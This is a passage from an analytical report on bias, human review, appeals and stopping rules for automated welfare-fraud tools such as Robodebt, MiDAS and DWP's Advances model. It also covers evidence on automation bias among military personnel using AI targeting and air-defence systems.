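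The city trained the model on past investigations and then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. By contrast, the city's caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, but seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

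To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants labelled "investigation-worthy", it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other applicants, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and the "investigation-worthy" label, and the two groups' shares of wrongful flags became almost equal. But the city corrected only for nationality, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

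From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The bias mostly reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, and flagged applications were about as likely to deserve one as under the old process.

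Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was probably too low, because investigation-worthy cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off, but a low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. Some of the change may have been due to chance. If a model wrongly flags 14% of men and 17% of women, it takes roughly 2,200 people of each sex to detect the difference reliably, and a three-month pilot may not include that many.

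Because the city had replaced the old process completely, it had no current decisions by caseworkers to compare with the model's, so it couldn't tell whether the model had changed or the applicants had. If it had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it would have had a comparison group throughout the summer.

The City of Amsterdam had promised in the Dutch algorithm register to decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for its citizens. In late November 2023 it announced that it was shelving the project, on which, according to the Pulitzer Center, it had spent a vast amount of time and money. The figures are somewhat uncertain, because data protection law meant the city had to run Lighthouse Reports' tests itself, and it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. But the test on old applications clearly failed to predict how the model would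 treat new ones.

### Britain's fairness analyses

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has for years used its Advances model to score requests for an advance on a first Universal Credit payment. A member of staff decides on the high-risk requests. An internal analysis, which campaigners obtained and Computer Weekly reported, found disparities but "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". DWP then published a fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group and how often staff then refused the advance. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral.

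| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

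DWP considers a result good if both ratios point in the same direction, because a group that the model refers more often should also have more correct referrals. By this standard the model failed for non-UK nationals and for people over 45. DWP concluded that there was minimal concern of discrimination, kept the model in use, and promised to retrain it.

A model can meet this standard and still wrongly refer one group much more often than another. Suppose it refers 100 of every 10,000 single claimants, 50 of them wrongly. Based on the ratios for couples, it would then refer 83 of every 10,000, about 73 of them wrongly. It would wrongly refer couples almost 50% more often than single people, in a category that DWP assessed as good.

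With the same starting figures for UK nationals, the model would wrongly refer 50 of every 10,000 UK nationals and about 117 of every 10,000 non-UK nationals, which is a large bias by the measure Amsterdam chose. But Amsterdam's 22% gap between women and men is a ratio of 1.22, which DWP would not call "notable" because it is below 1.25.

DWP advises caution with the figure for people over 65 because the sample is small, at only 0.1% of the observations. A small sample makes modest disparities hard to detect, but this difference was statistically significant, and a ratio of 49 is too large to dismiss as noise.

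DWP has good safeguards against automation bias. Staff don't see a risk rating or know that a model made the referral, and they also receive a random sample of low-risk requests. This resembles the queue proposed for Mark. But DWP uses the same staff's decisions to measure the model's accuracy. If they demanded less evidence before refusing a foreigner, the model's referrals of foreigners would look more accurate. Re-examining a sample of refusals and approvals blind, with nationality hidden, would show whether this happens.

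The harm to people whom staff approve after a referral seems modest, since their payment is typically delayed by one day. The direct benefit is also modest. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that, according to the department's top official, the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected.

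Frequent analysis does little for public oversight if the results stay inside the department. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported a weekly fairness analysis, but Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. DWP's reply, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That may be literally true, because the Advances model sends requests to staff who check them before payment.

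Only 21% of Universal Credit reviews find a payment error, according to Administrative Fairness Lab research cited by IBTimes UK. DWP is testing a model to select claims for review, which should raise that figure if it works. But DWP also needs to publish the figure separately for each group, because a model could raise the average to 30% while most of the needless reviews fell on foreign nationals.

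### When the agency doesn't know who belongs to which group

DWP could analyse only one legally protected characteristic, age, because fewer than 70% of the people the model rated high-risk had answered its optional equality questions. DWP's 70% minimum is sensible, since people who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer, but it means the published assessment contains nothing on race, sex or religion.

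An agency in this position could have a statistics office contact a random sample of claimants and follow up with those who don't reply. A sample of a few hundred in which nearly everyone answers can be more informative than a million forms that half of people left blank. The reviewers should never see the answers.

Seeded cases need no data about real people. Westmark can change an invented claimant's name and birthplace and see whether Mark decides differently. This wouldn't reveal a bias that works through proxies such as postcode and number of employers, though, because those are the same in both versions of the file.

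### Reviewers who aim for the number

A manager who worries that regulators will see a low override rate as rubber-stamping might order Mark to override at least 10% of flags. Mark could comply by overriding every tenth flag without reading it, or by overriding only flags on citizens he likes.

Mark would probably also learn to meet a target for review time by leaving files open. Westmark should not set a target for either number. It should judge reviewers mainly by blind re-examination and seeded cases, where the easiest way to do well is to read the file.

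### When overrides become training data

Training a tool on reviewers' overrides can build their prejudices into it. Developers often want to do this because each override looks like an expert's correction. The repaired tool described at the start wrongly flags 80 citizens and 20 foreign nationals, or 1% of each group. Mark clears 60 of the citizens and 5 of the foreign nationals. If Westmark then labels the people he cleared as harmless and the rest as suspicious, its new training data will label 25% of these citizens and 75% of these foreign nationals as suspicious, although all 100 people are innocent.

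The next version of the tool will tend to flag more foreign nationals, and Mark will agree with it more often. The override rate will fall and reviews will get faster, so a manager who looks only at those two figures will think the update succeeded.

The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues studied remained biased by nationality even with a fair AI, so a model trained on their choices could learn a preference that its designers had removed. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a similar loop in the childcare benefits system. The model adapted with experience, without meaningful human oversight, and reproduced its own discrimination against people who weren't Dutch nationals.

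DWP's plan to retrain the Advances model carries a similar risk. If the new training data include refusals by staff, any bias in those refusals will enter the model, and DWP's current measure won't detect the bias because it counts the same refusals as correct.

Westmark should investigate overrides as signs of a possible fault and keep them out of the training data until someone has independently confirmed the facts. It can train the tool on the randomly chosen claims that officials re-examined blind, though a few hundred a year may be too few to build a whole model. In that case, it should at least reserve some of them as a test set and never train the tool on them. Before each update, it can run the old and new versions on the test set and compare how often each wrongly flags citizens and foreign nationals.

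## Appeals, correction and stopping a system

Monitoring may show Westmark that it wrongly pursues too many foreign nationals, but Ana has to appeal to get her benefit back. If the city's letter came late or left out what she had supposedly done, she can lose before anyone considers her payslips. If she wins, Westmark still has to find the other claimants harmed by the same fault and decide whether to keep using the tool.

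### From the letter to a fresh decision

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to issue fraud findings, most of them without an investigator. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. Meanwhile, the state imposed penalties, garnished wages and kept tax refunds (WKAR, 2017). Westmark should count Ana's time limit for appealing from the day she receives the letter, and keep paying her until someone has decided her appeal.

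The letter also has to contain a reason she can dispute, such as "Employer B reported €400 that is missing from your March declaration". In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials could not give parents such a reason. The tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of inaccuracy, and according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the officials who checked high-risk applications had no information about why the model had flagged them. They also could not see from the file that the model used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as an input, which gave non-Dutch applicants higher scores (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

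Ana also needs to see the evidence against her, and Westmark should have to prove its case. Australia's Robodebt scheme put the burden of proof on benefit recipients instead. To compare tax records with the income people had reported each fortnight, it spread their annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months and truthfully reported no income. Her average income is A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount every fortnight she was on benefits. When people did not explain such a discrepancy, the government decided that they owed it money.

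Before automation, an officer began by making basic inquiries in about 20,000 cases a year, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Government to Pay $1.8 Billion Over Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme*. EDPS says Robodebt staff were responsible for checking the notices. But the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The commission recommended that the benefits agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows collection.

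The person who hears the appeal should be free to decide the case again. In Australia this is called merits review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that a tribunal "stands in the shoes" of the official and decides on all the evidence, including evidence the official never had. Courts usually check only whether a decision was lawful, which is a weak test for bias because a prejudiced official can often give a lawful reason.

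An independent person hearing an appeal can still repeat the agency's mistake by accepting its view of the case. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld rulings against parents in the childcare benefits scandal and later had to examine its own conduct, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). Westmark's appeal officer should therefore read Ana's documents before seeing the tool's flag or Mark's reasons.

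If Ana wins, Westmark should pay her the arrears and refund any penalty. It should also remove the accusation from every database that received it, because one accusation could lead to another. In the Dutch case, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, being on a tax authority blacklist raised a person's risk score for childcare benefits.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of bias

Few people appeal, even when the decision is wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined 62,784 fraud findings from the MiDAS period that nobody had appealed, compared with 4,955 cases resolved on appeal. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, or about 44,000 in total.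 Even if every appeal had succeeded, only about a tenth of the wrong findings would have been corrected on appeal.

Most of the people cleared had been overpaid, as MiDAS had correctly flagged, but had not intended to commit fraud. The 44% error rate among cases sent to an investigator shows that this step was a poor safeguard. That figure doesn't show that investigators halved the error rate, because the cases they received may have differed from the rest.

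The estimate also depended on which cases the state reviewed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first, partial review put the share of wrong findings at 93%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that, by the following May, the agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year. The final figure was 70%. An agency that can re-examine only some of its decisions should choose them at random.

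Appeals are even less reliable for comparing groups. Suppose Westmark is wrong equally often about citizens and foreign nationals, but foreign nationals appeal less often, and mostly when they have a strong case. For simplicity, suppose also that the appeal officer is always right.

| | Citizens | Foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Benefits stopped | 400 | 100 |
| Benefits stopped wrongly | 100 | 25 |
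| Appeals | 100 | 10 |
| Successful appeals | 40 | 5 |
| Mistakes never corrected | 60 | 20 |

The director could divide successful appeals by benefits stopped, get 10% for citizens and 5% for foreign nationals, and conclude that Westmark treats citizens worse. The claimants' union could divide successful appeals by all appeals, get 40% for citizens and 50% for foreign nationals, and conclude that Westmark treats foreign nationals worse. Both would be wrong, because Westmark wrongly stopped the benefits of 1.25% of each group.

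After the appeals, though, uncorrected mistakes affect 0.75% of citizens and 1% of foreign nationals. This result is unfair even though the decision process and the appeal officer were both fair. Helping foreign nationals to appeal would narrow the gap, but Westmark can find most of the remaining 80 people only by looking for them itself.

Appeals are still a good way to discover faults that nobody thought to test for. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights began its own investigation of the benefits authority after receiving several dozen complaints, according to Equinet. Tens of thousands of parents had been wrongly accused, but the institute needed only those few complaints to identify what to investigate.

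### Reopening every decision with the same fault

On 8 March 2017, Professor Terry Carney gave the first of five tribunal decisions explaining why Robodebt was unlawful. A minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* said the Commission had counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal held that averaging was wrong. The government neither appealed nor changed its policy. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reported that in another 114 decisions, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the relevant law.

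The manager of the government's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person per year, so even with the branch's other work, somebody could have read the ones that went against the government. The Royal Commission found that neither department involved had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or bringing important ones to senior officials.

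The scheme continued for 32 months after Carney's first decision. According to Carney (2020), the government abandoned it on 19 November 2019, the morning after conceding it could not defend a test case. By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The correction then applied to a whole group of debts, including those of people who had never complained. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared a debt invalid if it relied solely on averaging, with no other evidence that the person had earned a steady income. By the time of the settlement, the government had already refunded A$707.9 million, about 94% of what it had collected.

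Further compensation has been slower. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the court approved up to A$548.5 million more, including costs, but people had to register for a share, and only about 116,000 did. Some may have thought a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 wasn't worth the trouble, but an agency that already knows whom it harmed should pay them without an application. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. Total redress comes to about A$2.4 billion, most of it cancelled or refunded debts, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

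Ana's appeal shows that Employer B paid her March wages in April. Westmark should use this to search for similar claims, such as those in which the discrepancy disappears if wages are moved by one month. The search should include closed cases and people who have already repaid. Westmark should stop collecting money from everyone identified and restore their payments while it decides what to do.

Westmark can then cancel all the decisions at once, as Australia did, or re-examine each one, as Michigan did. Cancelling is faster but writes off some debts that people do owe. Re-examining keeps the sound decisions, but Michigan did not finish until August 2017, almost four years after the first findings. If the fault makes a decision unlawful, or most of the affected decisions are wrong, it should cancel them all.

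A fault in how the tool selects people is harder to correct. If Westmark discovers that its model used nationality, it can rescore the old claims without it and list the people who are no longer flagged. But some of them will have made real errors. Similarly, some people who received an automated Robodebt letter and sent in their payslips turned out to owe money, and neither settlement compensated them. Denying compensation seems less fair where the selection was discriminatory, because citizens who made the same errors were not flagged. Westmark could reasonably recover the overpayments from those who made real errors but cancel any penalties.

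Removing nationality from the model would protect only future claimants. The Dutch tax authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). It finished deleting them in mid-2020, according to Pinsent Masons. Before deleting such data, an authority should use it to identify the people the authority harmed.

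### A rule for stopping the tool

The Royal Commission concluded that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised it. Officials who have promised savings will usually find a reason to wait, so Westmark should write its stopping rule before it starts using the tool:

- The measure is the share of innocent people in each group whom the city investigates after review, estimated from blind re-examination.
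- The limit is a ratio between the groups outside 0.80–1.25, confirmed by a second random sample. A court ruling that the method is unlawful, or a known fault that is still stopping people's benefits, triggers suspension immediately.
- The head of the city's audit office can suspend the tool alone, on the same day. Only the council can restart it, after publishing the results of a new test.
- Random selection takes over. Officials read claims drawn by lot, with nationality hidden, and investigate only if a document gives them grounds.

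The head of audit can suspend the system because she isn't responsible for the savings. A national body could do the same for many agencies at once. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider creating a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. In March 2026 an Australian MP was still calling for such a framework, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

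Westmark can calculate in advance how many more errors officials would miss if it suspended the tool. In the earlier test example, the tool flags 1,540 of 10,000 claims, and these contain 400 of the 500 serious errors. Mark's queue also includes 770 unflagged claims, which contain about nine more. Without the tool, officials could read 2,310 randomly drawn claims in the same working time, and these would contain about 115 errors. Suspension would therefore leave nearly 300 more errors unfound, though the city could look for most of them later.

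The manual process also needs enough staff. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that in December 2022, Michigan's agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had not made payments in nearly 80% of them. People waiting for a human decision can go without money just as long as people a computer has wrongly accused. If Westmark falls behind, it should pay the claims and check them afterwards.

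#### When the old process was worse

The best argument against a quick suspension is that the officials may have been more biased before they had the tool. In Westmark's test, officials without the tool wrongly pursued both groups twice as often as officials with it. The ratio between the groups was 3 with or without the tool, which is high enough to trigger suspension, but returning to the old process would raise the number of people wrongly investigated from 532 to 1,064. In the child protection trial by Grimon and Mills, access to the score reduced both injuries and racial disparities, so withdrawing it because of an unconfirmed alarm could have hurt children.

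The argument requires current evidence of how officials decide without the tool, which Amsterdam lacked during its pilot. Westmark could get it by sending a random tenth of claims to officials who never see the tool's output, and checking the facts of those claims in full. That group would include about 190 foreign nationals who should not be investigated. By the monitoring formula, detecting a difference as large as the one in the test (12% with the tool and 24% without it) takes about 157 such people in each arm. Detecting a difference between 12% and 15% would take about 2,000 in each arm, so a city of Westmark's size could confirm only a large advantage for the tool.

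A Dutch state commission has urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile people for fraud because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). A halt may not reduce discrimination if caseworkers go back to choosing files on instinct, whereas random selection would at least give every claimant the same chance of being checked.

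Evidence that the tool works better than the old process can justify keeping it on while Westmark repairs a disparity, but not if the method is unlawful. While the tool stays on, nobody should lose a benefit because of a flag until a second official has decided the case afresh. If the director has no current comparison with the old process when the tool crosses the limit, she can't claim that the old process was worse, and the tool should stay off until she has one.

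## How military personnel respond to AI recommendations

When an AI system mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the officer who approves the air strike may be the last person able to catch the mistake, since a death can't be reversed on appeal the way a wrongly withdrawn benefit can. Dorsey and Bo (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort this kind of oversight. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that legal and ethical scholars often go further and assume officers will approve whatever the system recommends, though hardly anyone has tested that assumption.

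A few research teams have now tested this assumption, two of them with military personnel. They found less deference than the scholars expected, but under conditions much easier than war.

### Advice on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft.

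In most of these rounds, a "team member" then offered an identification, and the participant could keep their first answer or switch to the team member's. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described it as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. Psychologists call the overconfidence that comes with a little knowledge the Dunning-Kruger effect. The researchers scored each participant's background in AI with a short quiz and questions about what they had heard about AI and whether they had used AI tools or written code. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated chance of participants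 switching their answer was 20% for those with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% for those with scores in between, and was 16% for those with the highest.

The researchers predicted the shape of this curve before they ran the survey, but it doesn't measure over-reliance, because it counts good and bad switches alike. Someone who has misread a wing tip should switch when the advice is right. Judged by switching alone, the experts would look more averse to AI than the complete beginners. Better evidence that knowledge helped comes from participants who had done badly during practice. As their background in AI increased, the share of their switches that corrected a mistake rose from around 50% to nearly 70%. The estimate for the experts is also uncertain, because three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale where the highest score was 0.86.

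People also held human and AI advisers to different standards. They switched most often for a human analyst described as extensively tested, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was still being tested.

### Cadets at West Point

The participants in that survey were civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

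| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The percentages in brackets are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. They understate over-reliance because they include rounds with correct advice, which can't mislead anyone. The fourth row covers only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the samples, such as age, sex and practice scores. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

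The 45% figure is much harder to interpret. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice, which should produce about 524 rounds with advice. The study has 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who had already identified the aircraft correctly had no different answer to switch to, yet they seem to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. About 258 of the 516 rounds should have contained correct advice. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, the AI would have confirmed a correct answer in about 200 of those rounds. Most of the 229 supposed rejections may therefore not have been rejections. These counts don't establish Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups discounted correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

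The cadets' advantage in resisting wrong advice is better supported, though it has several possible explanations. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance when there are only two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow advice, so part of what the researchers counted as automation bias may have been sensible. The gap remained after they adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment can't fully account for differences in skill.

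The samples also differ because the public took the survey in nine countries in 2022, while the American cadets took it in May 2025, when young people had much more experience of AI. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for a bonus of 0.1% of their course marks, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

One result suggests that the cadets were using better judgment, not just sticking to their answers. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested, whereas matched members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets may have done better because their education covers AI, but say they can't prove it. An academy could find out by teaching half of a year group about AI first and testing everyone before the other half takes the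 course.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Deciding whether to bomb a building is very different from identifying a drawing of an aeroplane. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who decided whether to approve strikes in simulated scenarios. The intelligence came either from human analysts or from a replica the researchers had built of a real AI system that supports targeting decisions.

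Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people rather than AI. The difference was largest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage, which includes harm to civilians. According to Shereshevsky, the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and the difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

An officer who approves a strike on an analyst's recommendation can blame the analyst if it goes wrong, but it may be less clear who is responsible for an AI's recommendation. Before they had results, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, named such gaps in accountability as a reason personnel might rely more on people. If that was the cause, fear of blame discouraged reliance on AI, unlike in the Polish jobcentres,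 where it was safer to agree with the computer.

The researchers call the lower approval rate for AI recommendations algorithm aversion, but it doesn't show that following the AI would have led to better decisions. It also doesn't show whether participants trusted both the AI and human analysts too much. If only half of the targets were sound, and participants approved 70% of the strikes recommended by an analyst and 60% of those recommended by the AI, they would look averse to AI but still approve too many of its recommendations.

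The study abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) says that explanatory features reduced aversion and promoted more thoughtful evaluations. But Benk and Miller's results suggest that explanations can raise approvals merely by making people less cautious. According to a reader's comment under the post, the study's second experiment added three pieces of source data, which would at least give an officer something to check.

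### What the reports about Lavender show

The experiments seem to contradict the best-known account of AI targeting in a real war. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli military was using a system called Lavender to identify suspected fighters in Gaza. According to a summary of such reports in *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader of Schneier on Security, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and many operators reportedly trusted it so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

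One officer spending 20 seconds on each target could approve 37,000 targets in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At 12 minutes each, the time a proper review took in the national benefits office described earlier, the same list would take 7,400 hours, or more than 40 officers working full time for a month. Twenty seconds was the shortest time reported, not the average, so the actual workload was more than 206 hours. But an officer could not learn much about a person's life in 20 seconds, so an approval that quick would involve very little review.

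Citing a December 2024 investigation by *The Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues conclude that the early reports were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. According to the legal journal JUSTICE, only a military commander can make the final decision to use force in the Israeli military. Mimran, a legal expert who took part in such deliberations, told SIGNAL Media that once a system has located a target, a team weighs the intelligence, the risks and the legality of the attack. He was talking about Gospel, a different system, so his account may not apply to Lavender.

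A rule about who approves a target doesn't show how long the decision takes, and a commander could also approve one in 20 seconds. Outsiders can't settle the question with current public evidence. RUSI, a British defence think tank, urged caution over claims about what Israel's targeting AI can do, because the systems are highly classified and misinformation and disinformation surround the war.

The two accounts of these errors call for different remedies. If operators approved names too quickly, they needed more time and better evidence, but more careful operators would have helped much less if commanders accepted too low a level of confidence. Suppose a command targets anyone the system rates as at least 90% likely to be a fighter. Even if the ratings are accurate and every officer follows the rules, up to 100 names in a list of 1,000 will be wrong. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point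 about their own research, saying that when standing procedures require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the mistakes come from the organisation and not from the operator's automation bias.

### Why a survey may not predict behaviour in war

Israeli personnel could have been sceptical in the experiment and still have approved Lavender's suggestions quickly, because the conditions were so different.

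Survey participants judge a handful of cases with no reason to hurry, while an officer in a targeting cell may have hundreds waiting and a commander who wants more by the evening. Participants are also using the system for the first time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has checked 200 recommendations and found them all sound will probably look less closely at the next one. Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching, which is plausible when the question is how many civilian deaths they would accept.

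According to a reader's summary of the Israeli experiments, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If the summary is accurate, officers who have just lost friends might approve many more strikes than they would in a quiet room, whether a person or an AI recommended them.

What the officer can see also matters. In experiments by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI input made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because they were confident in what they perceived directly. An officer watching a street can compare the system's output with what is happening there, but one who receives a name, a score and an address has nothing to compare them with unless the file includes the intelligence behind the score. Allegheny's call screeners could make such a comparison because they heard about each child directly, and they tended to disagree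 with wrong scores.

This evidence doesn't prove that soldiers over-rely on AI in war, because stress could just as well make them ignore it, as the crew of the USS Vincennes may have done in 1988.

### Patriot, AEGIS and the USS Vincennes

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are air defence systems that detect, track and shoot down incoming aircraft and missiles. Their automation is much older than Lavender's, but they have given soldiers and sailors recommendations for decades. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services use them. Either system can leave identification to people, identify threats but wait for a person to fire, or fire by itself unless somebody stops it.

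The US Army's 2002 guidance for its Patriot missile defense system made automatic engagement the default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Critics said the Army's training relied more on rote drills than on judgment, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews a reason to trust the system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft as threats and shot them down, killing three people.

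Human review did not prevent some of that year's friendly fire incidents. In these, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an engagement with a target that the system had misidentified. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that human and machine failures had combined. It found fault with the operating philosophy, the displays and the software, so blaming the operator would have left most of the causes in place.

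The Navy favoured its sailors' judgment over automation. Several qualified people help to identify each radar track, even when AEGIS could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. The manual told crews to get as many of their own aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified one. But if time was short and they did not receive the correct signal, they had to assume the aircraft was an enemy. Even a crew that distrusts its equipment can therefore end up firing if it has no time to check.

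In July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had been warned of an assault that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. The crew expected an attack, and this seems to have affected how they interpreted what they saw.

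The system's output was correct, and people died because the crew acted on something else. Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected the output, while Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say the crew did not seem to recognise it. If the sailors disbelieved the output, they needed better grounds for trusting the system. If they never took it in, they needed a clearer display or fewer things to watch.

These accidents don't show which service had the better approach, because they are rare events 15 years apart and both systems have a long record of successful use. But they do illustrate why an armed force can't make its reviewers safer just by telling them to be more sceptical. Suppose a system wrongly marks 10 of every 1,000 friendly and civilian aircraft as hostile. A crew that always follows the system fires on those 10. A crew that overrides it at random one time in ten fires on nine of those,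 plus 99 of the 990 aircraft that the system identified correctly.

International commitments mostly address the danger of trusting machines too much. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, asks states to train personnel to understand what their systems can and can't do. The same provision names automation bias as a risk to reduce but doesn't mention unjustified rejection. A course could satisfy it by showing officers only cases like the Patriot shootings, which might make them more likely to repeat the mistake of the Vincennes.

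### When every target is lawful

In an article with Yuval Shany, another international lawyer, Shereshevsky argues that AI can greatly increase destruction without anyone breaking the law. This problem worries him most, and it would remain even if officers judged every recommendation perfectly.

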